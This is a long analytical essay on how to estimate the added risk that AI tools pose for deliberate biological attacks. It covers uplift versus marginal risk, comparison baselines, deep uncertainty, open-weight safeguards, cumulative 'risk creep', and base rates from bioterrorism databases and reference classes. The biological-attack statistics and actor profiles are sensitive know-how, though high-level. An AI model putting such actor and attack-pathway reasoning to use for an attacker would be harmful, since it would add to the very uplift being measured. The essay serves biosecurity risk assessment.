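# Estimating how much AI tools add to biological threats when data are sparse and capabilities change quickly

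## What is being estimated, and why the evidence is thin

An assessment of AI-enabled biological risk estimates how much an AI tool raises the probability that someone will deliberately cause disease with a biological agent, and how much harm would follow. Accidents in legitimate laboratories are a matter of biosafety rather than biosecurity and need a separate analysis. Several AI companies now test their models for abilities that an attacker could use, but the scores alone don't show how likely an attack is. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asks how much more likely a major epidemic would become if a study found that an AI system enables 10% more science graduates to complete a demanding laboratory task. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found substantial uncertainty about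 how much AI systems increase real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making biological weapons, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

### Risk, marginal risk and uplift

Risk combines the probability of a harmful event over a stated period with the size of the harm. The period matters because a 1% chance each year is nearly a 10% chance over a decade. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adopts the standard definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm. An AI model that could help an attacker is a hazard, but how much risk it creates depends on who wants to attack, what they can already do and what obstacles they face.

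A household example illustrates the other terms. In a hypothetical town, 20 people a year try to replace an electrical socket themselves. With a printed manual, 40% of them finish the job, and one finished socket in 1,000 starts a fire, so the yearly probability of a fire is about 20 × 0.4 × 0.001, or 0.8%. If a new video app raises the share who finish to 60%, the probability rises to 1.2%.

- *Uplift* is the gain in a person's chance of completing a task when a tool joins what they already have. The app's uplift is 20 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5.
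- *Baseline risk* is the yearly probability of the harm in the comparison world, meaning the tools and safeguards that would exist if the new tool did not. Here it is 0.8%.
- *Marginal risk* is the risk with the tool available minus the risk in the comparison world: 0.4 percentage points a year. If an average fire costs $50,000, the app adds $200 a year in expected damage.

Even this calculation can be wrong. More people may try because of the app, or they may learn from it to wire sockets safely, and a test of how many people finish wouldn't measure either effect. The estimate is also lower if the town already had a rival app.

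In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose judging open models (those whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download) by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what existing technology already poses. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet, and analysts who disagree about whether to discount what is already online will draw opposite conclusions from the same output. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six, including the one on biosecurity. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what was already available.

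Uplift needs reporting both as a ratio and in points. In Righetti's model, AI assistance raises the share of people with a science bachelor's degree who could complete the laboratory stage from about 1% to 11%, and the share of laboratory-trained biology PhDs from about 20% to 40%. The PhDs gain more points, but the graduates' chances grow elevenfold while the PhDs' only double. (These are assumptions about a future system, not measurements.)

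The kind of ability that improves also matters. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates gains in knowledge from gains in skill at the laboratory bench. Testers usually measure knowledge gains by asking people to write plans or protocols, and few public studies have tried to measure bench skill.

Uplift and marginal risk can differ greatly in size. Righetti concludes that a system with the 10-point effect on graduates, if it also helped with operational planning, might raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is a marginal risk of about 0.85 percentage points, which he converts into 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Getting from the 10-point uplift to the 0.85-point marginal risk requires assumptions about how many people there are of each kind, how many would attempt an attack, how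 often someone stops them and how often an attack spreads.

### The tools

The term "AI tool" covers very different systems. General language models, such as GPT and Claude, produce text and code on almost any subject. They might lower the knowledge barrier, because they help users find and combine published information and work out why an experiment failed. An agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can plan a task, run programs and act on the results. Agents might lower the coordination barrier, which is the difficulty of joining many specialised steps.

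Biological design tools are models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or sequences. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. Such tools might reduce the expertise needed for design, since they can propose molecules very different from any found in nature. Producing a dangerous organism still takes much more than designing a working protein. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) knew of no published study that had experimentally validated a novel human pathogen designed by AI.

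Laboratory automation, in which software-controlled robots do the physical work, might reduce the manual skill needed. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system in which language and vision models direct a two-armed robot. The robot grew and maintained cell cultures about as well as people do by hand. Anyone using such a system still needs the equipment and materials.

The distinction between chatbots and specialised biology programs is becoming less clear. Claude, a general language model, has designed new protein binders (molecules that attach to a chosen target) that worked in laboratory experiments. An assessor who examines only what a chatbot can explain will therefore miss what it can do when connected to specialised programs.

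There are also too many tools to study one at a time. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023–2024 as in the four years before. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the international report, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools surveyed had any safeguards.

### Deep uncertainty

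The standard definition of deep uncertainty comes from long-term policy analysis. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines uncertainty as deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. The research organisation RAND gives almost the same definition on its current page, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*.

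The risk of AI-assisted biological attack meets it in every respect. Specialists disagree about the model. Some think novices are held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the kind people acquire only through practice, whatever a chatbot tells them, while others think that barrier is overstated. Specialists also disagree about the probabilities. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk *without* advanced AI help runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70. People who accepted the same probabilities could still disagree about how much medical research to slow down to avoid a small chance of a very large disaster.

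Deep uncertainty differs from chance. Even if everyone knew that an attack had exactly a 1% probability each year, nobody could predict which year it would come, and further study would not help. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, call this kind of uncertainty variability and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from imperfect knowledge.

Much of the uncertainty is ordinary and shrinks with more data. Suppose researchers want to know what share of novices can finish a harmless laboratory exercise with a chatbot's help. If about half succeed in a trial of 50 people, the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points either way; with 500 people it falls to about 4. Even the larger trial would not show how many people would attempt an attack, or whether success at the exercise predicts success at anything more dangerous.

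Walker and colleagues arrange these situations on a scale. At one end is determinism, the unattainable state in which everything is known. Next is statistical uncertainty, which statistics can describe adequately. Under scenario uncertainty, analysts can list possible outcomes but cannot give their probabilities. Under recognised ignorance, they do not understand the mechanisms, and research can resolve only some of that ignorance. At the other end is total ignorance, where people do not know what they are missing.

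Walker and colleagues point out that anyone who attends only to statistical uncertainty is assuming that the model is about right. The margin of error on a trial of novices is statistical uncertainty, but uncertainty about how many people would attempt an attack is at least one level further along the scale. If a report gives a narrow interval for the trial and only a guess for the number of attackers, its precision covers only the easier part of the problem. More research may not reduce the total uncertainty, because it can reveal unsuspected complications. Still, good trials can settle parts of the problem, so it would be a mistake to call all of it deeply uncertain.

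### Why the evidence is thin

Past attacks would be the obvious source of evidence, but there have been very few. If the next ten years pass without an epidemic from a lone attacker, that would barely help to choose between Righetti's two estimates of the yearly probability, 0.15% and 1.0%, even though they differ almost sevenfold. Ten such years have a probability of 98.5% under the lower estimate and about 90% under the higher one.

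Intelligence services do not publish everything they know about foiled plots, and a would-be attacker who gave up because the work was too hard may leave no record. Developers also withhold test details, sometimes with good reason, because a precise account of where a model helped would be useful to an attacker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) ranks expert uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps skilled people, as the most relevant evidence about risk, but lists them for only one company, Anthropic, and not in a standardised form.

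Researchers cannot test the whole chain of events leading to a biological attack, because they may not recruit people who intend mass harm or let participants carry out an attack. Instead, they use written questions, plans that experts grade, computer exercises, and harmless laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, testers can let a model attempt a complete attack inside a simulated network called a cyber range. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds no single equivalent evaluation in biology.

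Combining results from tests of separate stages can introduce further errors. If half of the participants pass one stage and half pass another, the share who would pass both could be 25%, if success at each is independent, or 50%, if the same skilled people pass both. Testing different people at each stage does not show which figure is right. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures directly across studies, because the studies range from written benchmarks to controlled laboratory work.

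Evidence also goes out of date quickly, because developers release new models while a laboratory trial is still going through design, ethical approval, recruitment and analysis. The randomised laboratory study of 153 people discussed in Chan and colleagues' September 2026 review tested language models from mid-2025. Benchmark results have the same problem. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. By July 2026 *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* put frontier models at around 52%. A finding of no uplift from an older model therefore does not show that its successor provides none. Marginal risk does not necessarily rise in step with the scores, though, because the tools in the comparison world improve too.

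### Who asks for the estimates

Developers want estimates to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Many tie those decisions to capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protection. In 2025, according to BISI, major developers released models with heightened safeguards because testing beforehand could not rule out meaningful help to novices. They had no settled figure for the risk. Such a figure would help to show whether a threshold is set at the right level. Righetti, for instance, values the additional deaths in his main scenario at about $100 billion a year, a level of harm that is described as severe in OpenAI's safety framework.

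Governments have a wider range of decisions to make, such as how much to spend on preparedness, where a threat belongs in a national risk register, and whether to restrict a class of tools. They face the most pressure to decide early about open models because, as Kapoor and colleagues stress, nobody can recall the weights once copies are circulating.

Standard setters decide what a competent assessment must contain. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among its systemic risks and defines risk modelling as specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes the same family of threats in its members' area of consensus. Despite this agreement on the topic, there is no common standard for measuring the risks. The threshold results collected in *Harmonizing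 AI Safety Thresholds* are each company's assessment of itself against its own threshold.

An assessor first fixes the scenario and the comparison world, then estimates the baseline risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows the same order and measures uplift against the baseline. The assessment then needs tests of the tools, a model that combines the test results with the other inputs, and expert judgement for the quantities that no test supplies. The resulting estimate can then go to decision-makers, but it needs revising as the tools change.

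## Choosing the scenario and the comparison

Many official questions about AI and biological weapons are too vague to have a numerical answer. In its April 2026 policy, Anthropic set its upper biological threshold at a model's ability to "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond past catastrophes. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its model Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already give such help on a literal reading, but that this reading does not match the risk the company is worried about.

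Nobody can put a probability on "significant help". An assessor gets an answerable question by fixing five things.

- *The actor.* Righetti's classification starts with one to five people without advanced training and ends with world-class teams that probably have a state behind them. The budgets run from $10,000 to $10 billion.
- *The broad class of agent.* The main division is between diseases that spread from person to person and those that harm only the people directly exposed.
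- *The size of the harm,* usually a minimum number of deaths within a set time.
- *The period,* such as one named calendar year.
- *The safeguards in force,* both on the AI model and elsewhere, for example at companies that sell biological materials.

A specific question might read: "What is the probability that, during 2027, a group of one to five people acting without outside direction deliberately starts an outbreak of contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, if model M is sold to the public with its current safeguards?" The assessor then asks the same question about a world without model M and subtracts that probability from the first. The wording is clumsy, but it is specific enough that people who give different answers disagree about the facts rather than about the meaning of "help".

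### Two published scenarios

Righetti counts epidemics caused by lone actors. He defines a lone actor as one to five people who are not following the orders of a terrorist organisation or a state, and an epidemic as a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. These definitions exclude the anthrax letters of 2001, because anthrax did not spread between people, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, because more than five of its members worked on its weapons.

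A second scenario comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The institute asked them for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whoever caused it.

| | Righetti | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One to five people, undirected | Anyone |
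| Minimum deaths | 10,000 within three years | 100,000 |
| Period | A typical year | 2028 |
| AI ability assumed in the higher figure | 10 points more science graduates can complete the laboratory stage, and AI helps with operational plans | AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test |
| Yearly probability, before and after | 0.15% and 1.0% | 0.3% and 1.5% |

The two pairs of figures describe different events, so their rough similarity does not confirm either pair. Righetti's figures cover an epidemic started by a lone actor that kills 50,000 people, but not one started by a state programme that kills 200,000. The reverse is true of the institute's figures. The institute's summary doesn't define "human-caused", which on a plain reading also covers laboratory accidents.

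Subtracting Righetti's 0.15% from the institute's 0.3% does not give a usable estimate of the risk from states, larger groups and accidents. Adjusting for the institute's higher bar for deaths changes little. Righetti's 90% range for the deaths in an epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million, so on his assumptions about 95% of his epidemics would pass that bar, which lowers his figure only to about 0.14%. But the remaining 0.16% would come from subtracting one man's very uncertain central estimate from the median of a group of other people. The two figures also rest on different assumptions about AI. One of the institute's charts labels its starting figure as unconditional, which suggests that the 0.3% already includes whatever AI tools the experts expected to exist by 2028, while Righetti's 0.15% assumes no advanced AI help.

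The increases are also hard to compare, because each depends on AI achieving something different. A model could match the virologists on a written test without helping any graduate do lab work.

### Comparison worlds

After choosing the scenario, the assessor has to define a baseline, meaning what would exist without the model. Published assessments use at least four baselines.

The simplest baseline is a world without AI. This often means a world without language models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* defines its baseline that way, which leaves open whether biological design tools remain. Another option is a fixed date. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets its "High" threshold at meaningful help to novices beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, which already included GPT-3 and AlphaFold. A third option is today's internet. *Intolerable Risk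 Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of uplift typically compare a model's output with what people can find by searching the web. Search engines now show AI-written answers, so experimenters have to decide whether to allow them. The last option is the set of other models already released.

Suppose a new model does everything its rivals do and a little more, so the yearly risk is 0.50% in any world that contains it. The figures in this table are invented.

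| Comparison world | Yearly risk there | Marginal risk of the new model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.20% | 0.30 points | 2.5 |
| Tools of 2021 | 0.21% | 0.29 points | 2.4 |
| Today's internet | 0.25% | 0.25 points | 2.0 |
| Other models already released | 0.45% | 0.05 points | 1.1 |

The marginal risk is six times as large in the first row as in the last, although the model and the attackers are the same. All four figures are correct. The first measures how far AI of this standard has changed the risk, which is the government's question. The last measures how much the risk would change if the developer withheld this one model, which is the developer's question. Using the last figure to answer the government's question would understate the change in risk by a factor of six.

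Developers have not settled on one comparison, and some use two. According to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 survey of its members' practice, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model but could reconsider its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI had a similar provision alongside its 2021 comparison. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes the biological thresholds of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and neither quotation specifies a comparison.

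### Safeguards and open weights

A list of "other models already released" should include the safeguards on each. For example, a developer might offer a model only through its own website, where it refuses dangerous requests and monitors for misuse. With those safeguards, the model might add 0.04 percentage points to the yearly risk. Another company then releases the weights of an equally able model, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. If the second model brings the added risk to 0.20 points, its marginal risk over the first is 0.16 points. An assessor who compared only benchmark scores would estimate the marginal risk as zero, because the two models are equally able.

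*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* handles this with a multiplier for the form of release. The multiplier is 1 for access through a public interface and below 1 for access limited to vetted users, and it can be above 1 for open weights. In the invented example, it is 5 for open weights. Real values are hard to obtain. The paper's own multipliers, which it applies to cyberattacks, are assumptions, and according to the paper, replacing them would require independent audits.

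Kapoor and colleagues list users' ability to modify open models and run them on their own machines among the properties that set these models apart. A risk assessor should therefore test an open model without its safeguards. Because nobody can recall released weights, the model also becomes a permanent part of the baseline against which every later model is compared. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accordingly recommends retesting the affected parts when a developer changes the form of release, even if the model is the same.

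Safeguards can matter as much as AI ability. Righetti's main figures assume no new safeguards. In the institute's survey, the experts' median forecast for the same AI ability fell from 1.25% to 0.4% once they assumed that models had safeguards against misuse and that companies selling synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders. Leaving out safeguards could therefore, on its own, put an estimate off by a factor of three.

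### Ratio and difference

The institute's experts' estimate of the annual risk went from 0.3% to 1.5%. That can be described as a fivefold increase or as an increase of 1.2 percentage points. A fivefold increase on a risk of 0.01% would add 0.04 percentage points, one-thirtieth as much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms for this reason, and gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is a far greater loss than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

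The ratio is still useful because tests of AI tools can sometimes inform it when nobody knows the baseline. But even if AI multiplied the risk by exactly five, Righetti's baseline range of 0.02% to 1.4% would put the added risk anywhere between 0.08 and 5.6 percentage points. So a very good experiment on uplift can leave the added risk, which the decision depends on, almost as uncertain as before. A report that gives the ratio, the baseline and the added risk lets readers see which is least certain.

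### How small steps accumulate

Ratios also compound. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.3% and each of ten successive models raises it by 10% compared with the best tool already available. The risk is then 0.33% after the first release and 0.3% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 0.78%, after the tenth, which is 2.6 times the starting level.

The ten releases together add 0.48 points, but no single one looks alarming. The first adds 0.03 points and the tenth adds 0.07. A rule that forbade any model to add more than 0.1 points a year would allow all ten and the next three, even though the total increase after ten releases is nearly five times the limit for one model.

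Experiments would probably miss the steps too. Suppose that half the people in a trial succeed with the old model and that the new one raises the share by a tenth, to 55%. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points either way, so the researchers could easily report no significant uplift, and could do so for ten new models in a row.

The arithmetic assumes that each increase is real and that nothing offsets it, but some new models may add nothing, and better defences would lower the whole series. Several groups of researchers still consider the pattern a serious possibility. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to the frog that does not notice the water heating up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that total risk could grow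 exponentially if developers use existing models as the baseline, and argues that nobody should justify an open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues sensibly proposed measuring marginal risk, because without a comparison even a library would look dangerous. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their framework: specify the threat, analyse the existing risk, analyse the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, consider how hard that risk would be to defend against, and state the uncertainty and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about open models arose because earlier studies had covered different steps under different assumptions.

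Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues point out that a comparison can be informative even when nobody can measure the absolute risk well. They consider the approach sensible in general but object to using competitors' models as the baseline.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* gives the bluntest version of that objection. It argues that if a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, finding another equally careless laboratory would not excuse it. This is right, but it does not count against marginal risk as defined here. The second laboratory's accidents come on top of the first one's, so closing either would remove almost a full percentage point of risk a month, and a correct calculation of marginal risk would show that both are unacceptable.

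Williams and colleagues describe a man who works at five asbestos mines over his career, where exposure at any two is enough to make him ill. Each company can truthfully argue that he would have fallen ill even if he had never worked at its mine. Each company's marginal contribution is therefore zero, even though the mines together made him ill. Some courts hold all of the companies liable anyway. Similarly, if five equally capable AI models are available without safeguards, removing any one may achieve very little.

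Developers may be too quick to assume that their safeguards would achieve little when another model is already available. According to Williams and colleagues, one more unguarded model adds no misuse risk only if attackers know about the available model, can easily switch to it, and would find the two models together no more useful than either alone. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A developer also has to judge a rival model's abilities and safeguards from outside, often with little more than the rival's publications. If it overrates the abilities or underrates the safeguards, it will underestimate how much its own safeguards matter.

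When each company measures itself against the others, the least careful one also sets the safety standard for all of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which reviews twelve companies' frameworks, raises the same concern. OpenAI's provision is meant to limit this effect. The company says it would announce any reduction in its safeguards, keep them stronger than the rival's, and reduce them only if overall risk did not meaningfully rise. Two companies with that policy could still weaken their safeguards partway toward the level of a less careful third.

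A fixed comparison avoids the slide but has other faults. The Frontier Model Forum objects that it could hold back careful developers while others go ahead, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. A comparison with 2021 gradually becomes a measure of everything that has changed since then. Increases measured against a fixed starting point also can't be added across models. In the series of ten models, the tenth adds 0.48 points over the starting world, which is also the true total for all ten. Adding the ten models' separate increases would give 2.26 points, because the first step would be counted ten times, the second nine times, and so on. Increases over the best available tool add up to the correct total.

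The sensible approach is to report both comparisons. For the sixth model in the series, the entry would be 0.05 points over the best tool already available and 0.23 points over the starting world. The first figure shows how much risk withholding the model would avoid, and the second shows the total increase so far. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the more modest request that developers at least state which kind of baseline they use. It adds that they should be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Reporting both figures prevents a company from presenting the smaller one as if it were the larger, but it doesn't settle who should reduce the combined risk when no single company can achieve much alone.

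### Spreading skills and raising the ceiling

Even a well-chosen comparison covers only the scenario that the assessor picked. Righetti borrows Jonas Sandbrink's (2023) distinction between two ways that AI can add to biological risk. It can let more people do what only trained specialists could do before, or it can let the most skilled people do something that nobody could do before. Sandbrink connects the first mainly with language models and the second with biological design tools, though this division becomes less clear as the two kinds of tool merge.

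The two effects can add the same number of expected deaths but look different in an assessment. Suppose the yearly probability of an attack that kills a million people is 0.1%, which makes 1,000 expected deaths a year. That figure rises to 5,000 if AI spreads skills until the probability is 0.5%, or if AI leaves the probability unchanged but makes the attack five times as deadly. Yet the probability of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, which is Righetti's event, rises fivefold in the first case and not at all in the second. The institute's threshold of 100,000 deaths would not register the second case either, nor would a trial with novices. To detect a higher ceiling, an assessor needs expected deaths or several death-toll thresholds, and evidence about what experts can do with the tool.

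Righetti chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference, and he chose epidemics because they could kill far more people than most other attacks. His estimate therefore leaves out:

- organised groups with more than five members, and state weapons programmes;
- agents that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax;
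- attacks on crops;
- accidental releases, including accidents in weapons programmes;
- threats to use a weapon in order to extract concessions.

In several of these cases a higher ceiling could matter most, since a state programme already has the specialists that a lone actor lacks. Company thresholds divide actors in a similar way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* matches OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's lower threshold to novices who use known agents, and the two companies' upper thresholds to expert teams. It places state programmes outside all of these thresholds.

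Righetti suggests that readers might treat his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of the kind he describes. This is fair with regard to the scenarios he leaves out, which could only add to the total, but his estimate for the scenario he covers could be too high. If he has overestimated how many people would attempt an attack, for example, his result could be higher than the true total.

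## Estimating the risk before AI

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so assessors cannot estimate the baseline risk by counting past cases. They have to use less direct evidence, such as attacks that did far less harm, the number of years without such an epidemic, and the frequency of other extreme crimes.

### The record of attacks

Binder and Ackerman (2021) write in *Pick Your POICN* that most research on terrorism with unconventional weapons relies on theory or a handful of prominent cases. One prominent biological case, included in *How Prepared Are We for Possible Bioterrorist Attacks*, is the Rajneeshee cult's 1984 poisoning in Oregon, which made about 750 people ill and killed nobody. According to Righetti, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, but several attempts to produce biological agents failed and it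 turned to the nerve gas sarin. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on a 2015 risk analysis that lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Of these, only the anthrax letters killed anyone. Many incidents of this kind are hoaxes, threats or attacks without casualties.

The START consortium at the University of Maryland maintains the largest public record, the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) Event Database. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports that it holds 593 events from 1990 to 2024, including plots that never became attacks. Of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks, 28 involved a biological agent. Since 2011, all of the biological cases have involved toxins, which are poisons produced by living things, such as ricin, and do not spread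 from person to person.

Other counts differ, mainly because they include different things. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites 33 biological attacks by terrorists. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version of the START database and counted plots as well as attacks.

| Source | What it counts | Years | Number | Per year |
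|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From pandemics to preparedness* | Terrorist attacks with biological agents | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 |
| Binder | Biological attacks and attempted attacks | 1990–2024 | 28 | 0.8 |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Bioterrorism incidents | 1972–2014 | 42 | 1.0 |
| Tin and colleagues | All events involving biological agents, including plots | 1990–2020 | 123 | 4.0 |

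It is not obvious how to get from any of these rates to the baseline risk of an epidemic. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament faced this problem, as Bridget Williams describes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* They disagreed about whether to count only confirmed, successful uses of a biological weapon, or also attempts, or even cases in which someone might have used one if they could have obtained it. Most counted only events that would have met the exact terms of the question, which gave a historical rate of zero for most of the bioweapons questions. Although that count is correct, it is a poor estimate of the risk, because an event can be possible without having happened yet.

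### Fifty years without an event

Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has not yet caused a serious complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) describe a simple rule for such cases in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After *n* cases without the complication, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is above 30. For 50 years without a terrorist epidemic, the limit is 3/50, or 6% a year. If the risk were 6% a year, the chance of 50 years without such an epidemic would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%, and a higher risk would make that chance even lower.

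The 6% is an upper limit. To get a best guess, many statisticians would start from a prior, a belief about the risk that they then update with the data. A common choice for someone who knows very little is the Jeffreys prior, which here means adding half an event and one year to the record. The estimate is then 0.5/51, or about 1% a year. Starting with every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely would instead give 1/52, or about 2%. Stratigery's *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened* summarises a 2011 article by Raymond Freeman that lists 13 ways of estimating the frequency of a disaster that has never occurred. An analyst who reports the result of only one method should explain the choice.

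The more serious problem is that 50 quiet years provide little evidence for distinguishing between very different risks. If the true risk were 0.01% a year, the chance of seeing nothing in 50 years would be about 99.5%. At 0.15%, Righetti's central estimate for lone actors, it would be about 93%, and at 1% about 61%. An analyst who initially considered 0.01% and 1% equally likely would, after 50 quiet years, favor 0.01% by only 62 to 38. It would take about 350 quiet years for the evidence to favor 0.15% over 1% by 20 to 1.

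The choice of 50 years is also debatable. Much of the relevant laboratory technology did not exist in the 1970s, so data from the early years may be of little use for estimating today's risk. Counting only the last 20 years raises the upper limit to about 14% and the Jeffreys estimate to 2.4%, while counting 100 years lowers them to about 3% and 0.5%. If the comparison is with a world without language models, the count should also stop at about 2022, before chatbots came into wide use.

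### Reference classes

Years without a deliberate epidemic provide little evidence about the risk, so Righetti separately estimates two parts of a larger model: how many people would try to cause an epidemic and how many of them would succeed. For each, he looks for a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to provide a starting frequency.

An attempt here means at least one month of serious effort in a given year. One way to estimate how often people attempt to make biological weapons is to count past cases. The START database recorded 13 cases of individuals pursuing biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. At least half of those whose education is known had a degree. If half of all 13 did, that is about 6.5 cases among 21 million science graduates over 30 years, or roughly 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year.

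Another reference class is attempts to assassinate American presidents. Righetti suspects that the databases miss many biological attempts, and he assumes that the true rate might be about as high as the rate of publicly known assassination plots. He puts that rate at roughly 0.1 per million people a year. For 20 million science graduates, the first class implies one attempt every five years and the second implies two a year. If nothing else in the calculation changes, the second class makes the estimated risk from graduates ten times as high.

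The higher figure appears to contain an error. Righetti's main text divides 32 plots by 400 million people-years (one people-year is one person living for one year). But an average of 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years comes to about 14 billion people-years, or one plot for every 430 million. His appendix gives almost the same rate, one per 400 million, or 0.0025 per million. By that calculation, the rate from the assassination class is a quarter of the rate from biological attempts instead of ten times as high.

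Other reference classes include public mass shootings in the United States, at about 0.015 per million adults a year, and murder-suicides by airline pilots, at about 0.3 per million pilots. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than either. For science graduates, he estimates a rate of 0.03 per million, with a 90% range from 0.003 to 0.3. His estimate for biology PhDs with laboratory training is ten times as high, since they are more likely both to think of such an attack and to expect it to work.

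Success rates vary just as much between reference classes. When Righetti consulted the START database, it held 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 (45%) had succeeded. Among individuals pursuing biological agents, 10 of 48 (21%) had succeeded. These figures count obtaining a chemical or a toxin as a success, though neither could start an epidemic. Only 2 of the 32 plots against presidents (6%) injured the target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated robberies in another study (78%) succeeded. Righetti treats the presidential figure as a lower bound, because presidents have exceptional protection, and the robbery figure as an upper bound, because the study probably favoured successful robberies and the robbers had more resources. He uses these rates to estimate how many people would get past practical obstacles such as detection.

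### What the databases miss

An attempt that produces a weapon is more likely to become public than one abandoned after a few weeks. Suppose that 1,000 people try to obtain a weapon and 100 succeed, and that the public learns of 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. A database of public cases will then hold 80 successes and 90 failures. The success rate will appear to be 47% instead of 10%, and the number of attempts will appear to be 170 instead of 1,000.

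The two errors partly cancel. Multiplying 170 attempts by 47% gives 80 successes, not far from the true 100. A database with this bias can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how many people succeed but a badly wrong one of how many try and how hard it is to succeed.

Ricin gives a rough idea of how many cases the public record may miss. Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him they strongly believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it, a rate over thirty times as high. Nobody outside government can check the specialists' figure, and it may not apply to agents that are harder to obtain. But known cases show how easily one can stay hidden. According to CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026), the authorities who found ricin in an Ohio house in 2011 learned that the owner had made it ten years earlier.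 In 2008, ricin was found in a Las Vegas hotel room about a week after its occupant had gone to hospital with breathing problems.

Some foiled plots reach the courts. In 2026, Indian investigators charged three men over an alleged plot to poison people with ricin on behalf of ISIS (The Indian Express, *NIA files chargesheet in Gujarat Ricin bioterror plot*). But in the United States, state and local police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they have stopped. A database limited to attacks leaves out even the foiled plots that become public. *Breaking taboos* notes that START's earlier CBRN database held 517 cases of pursuit but only 224 of use.

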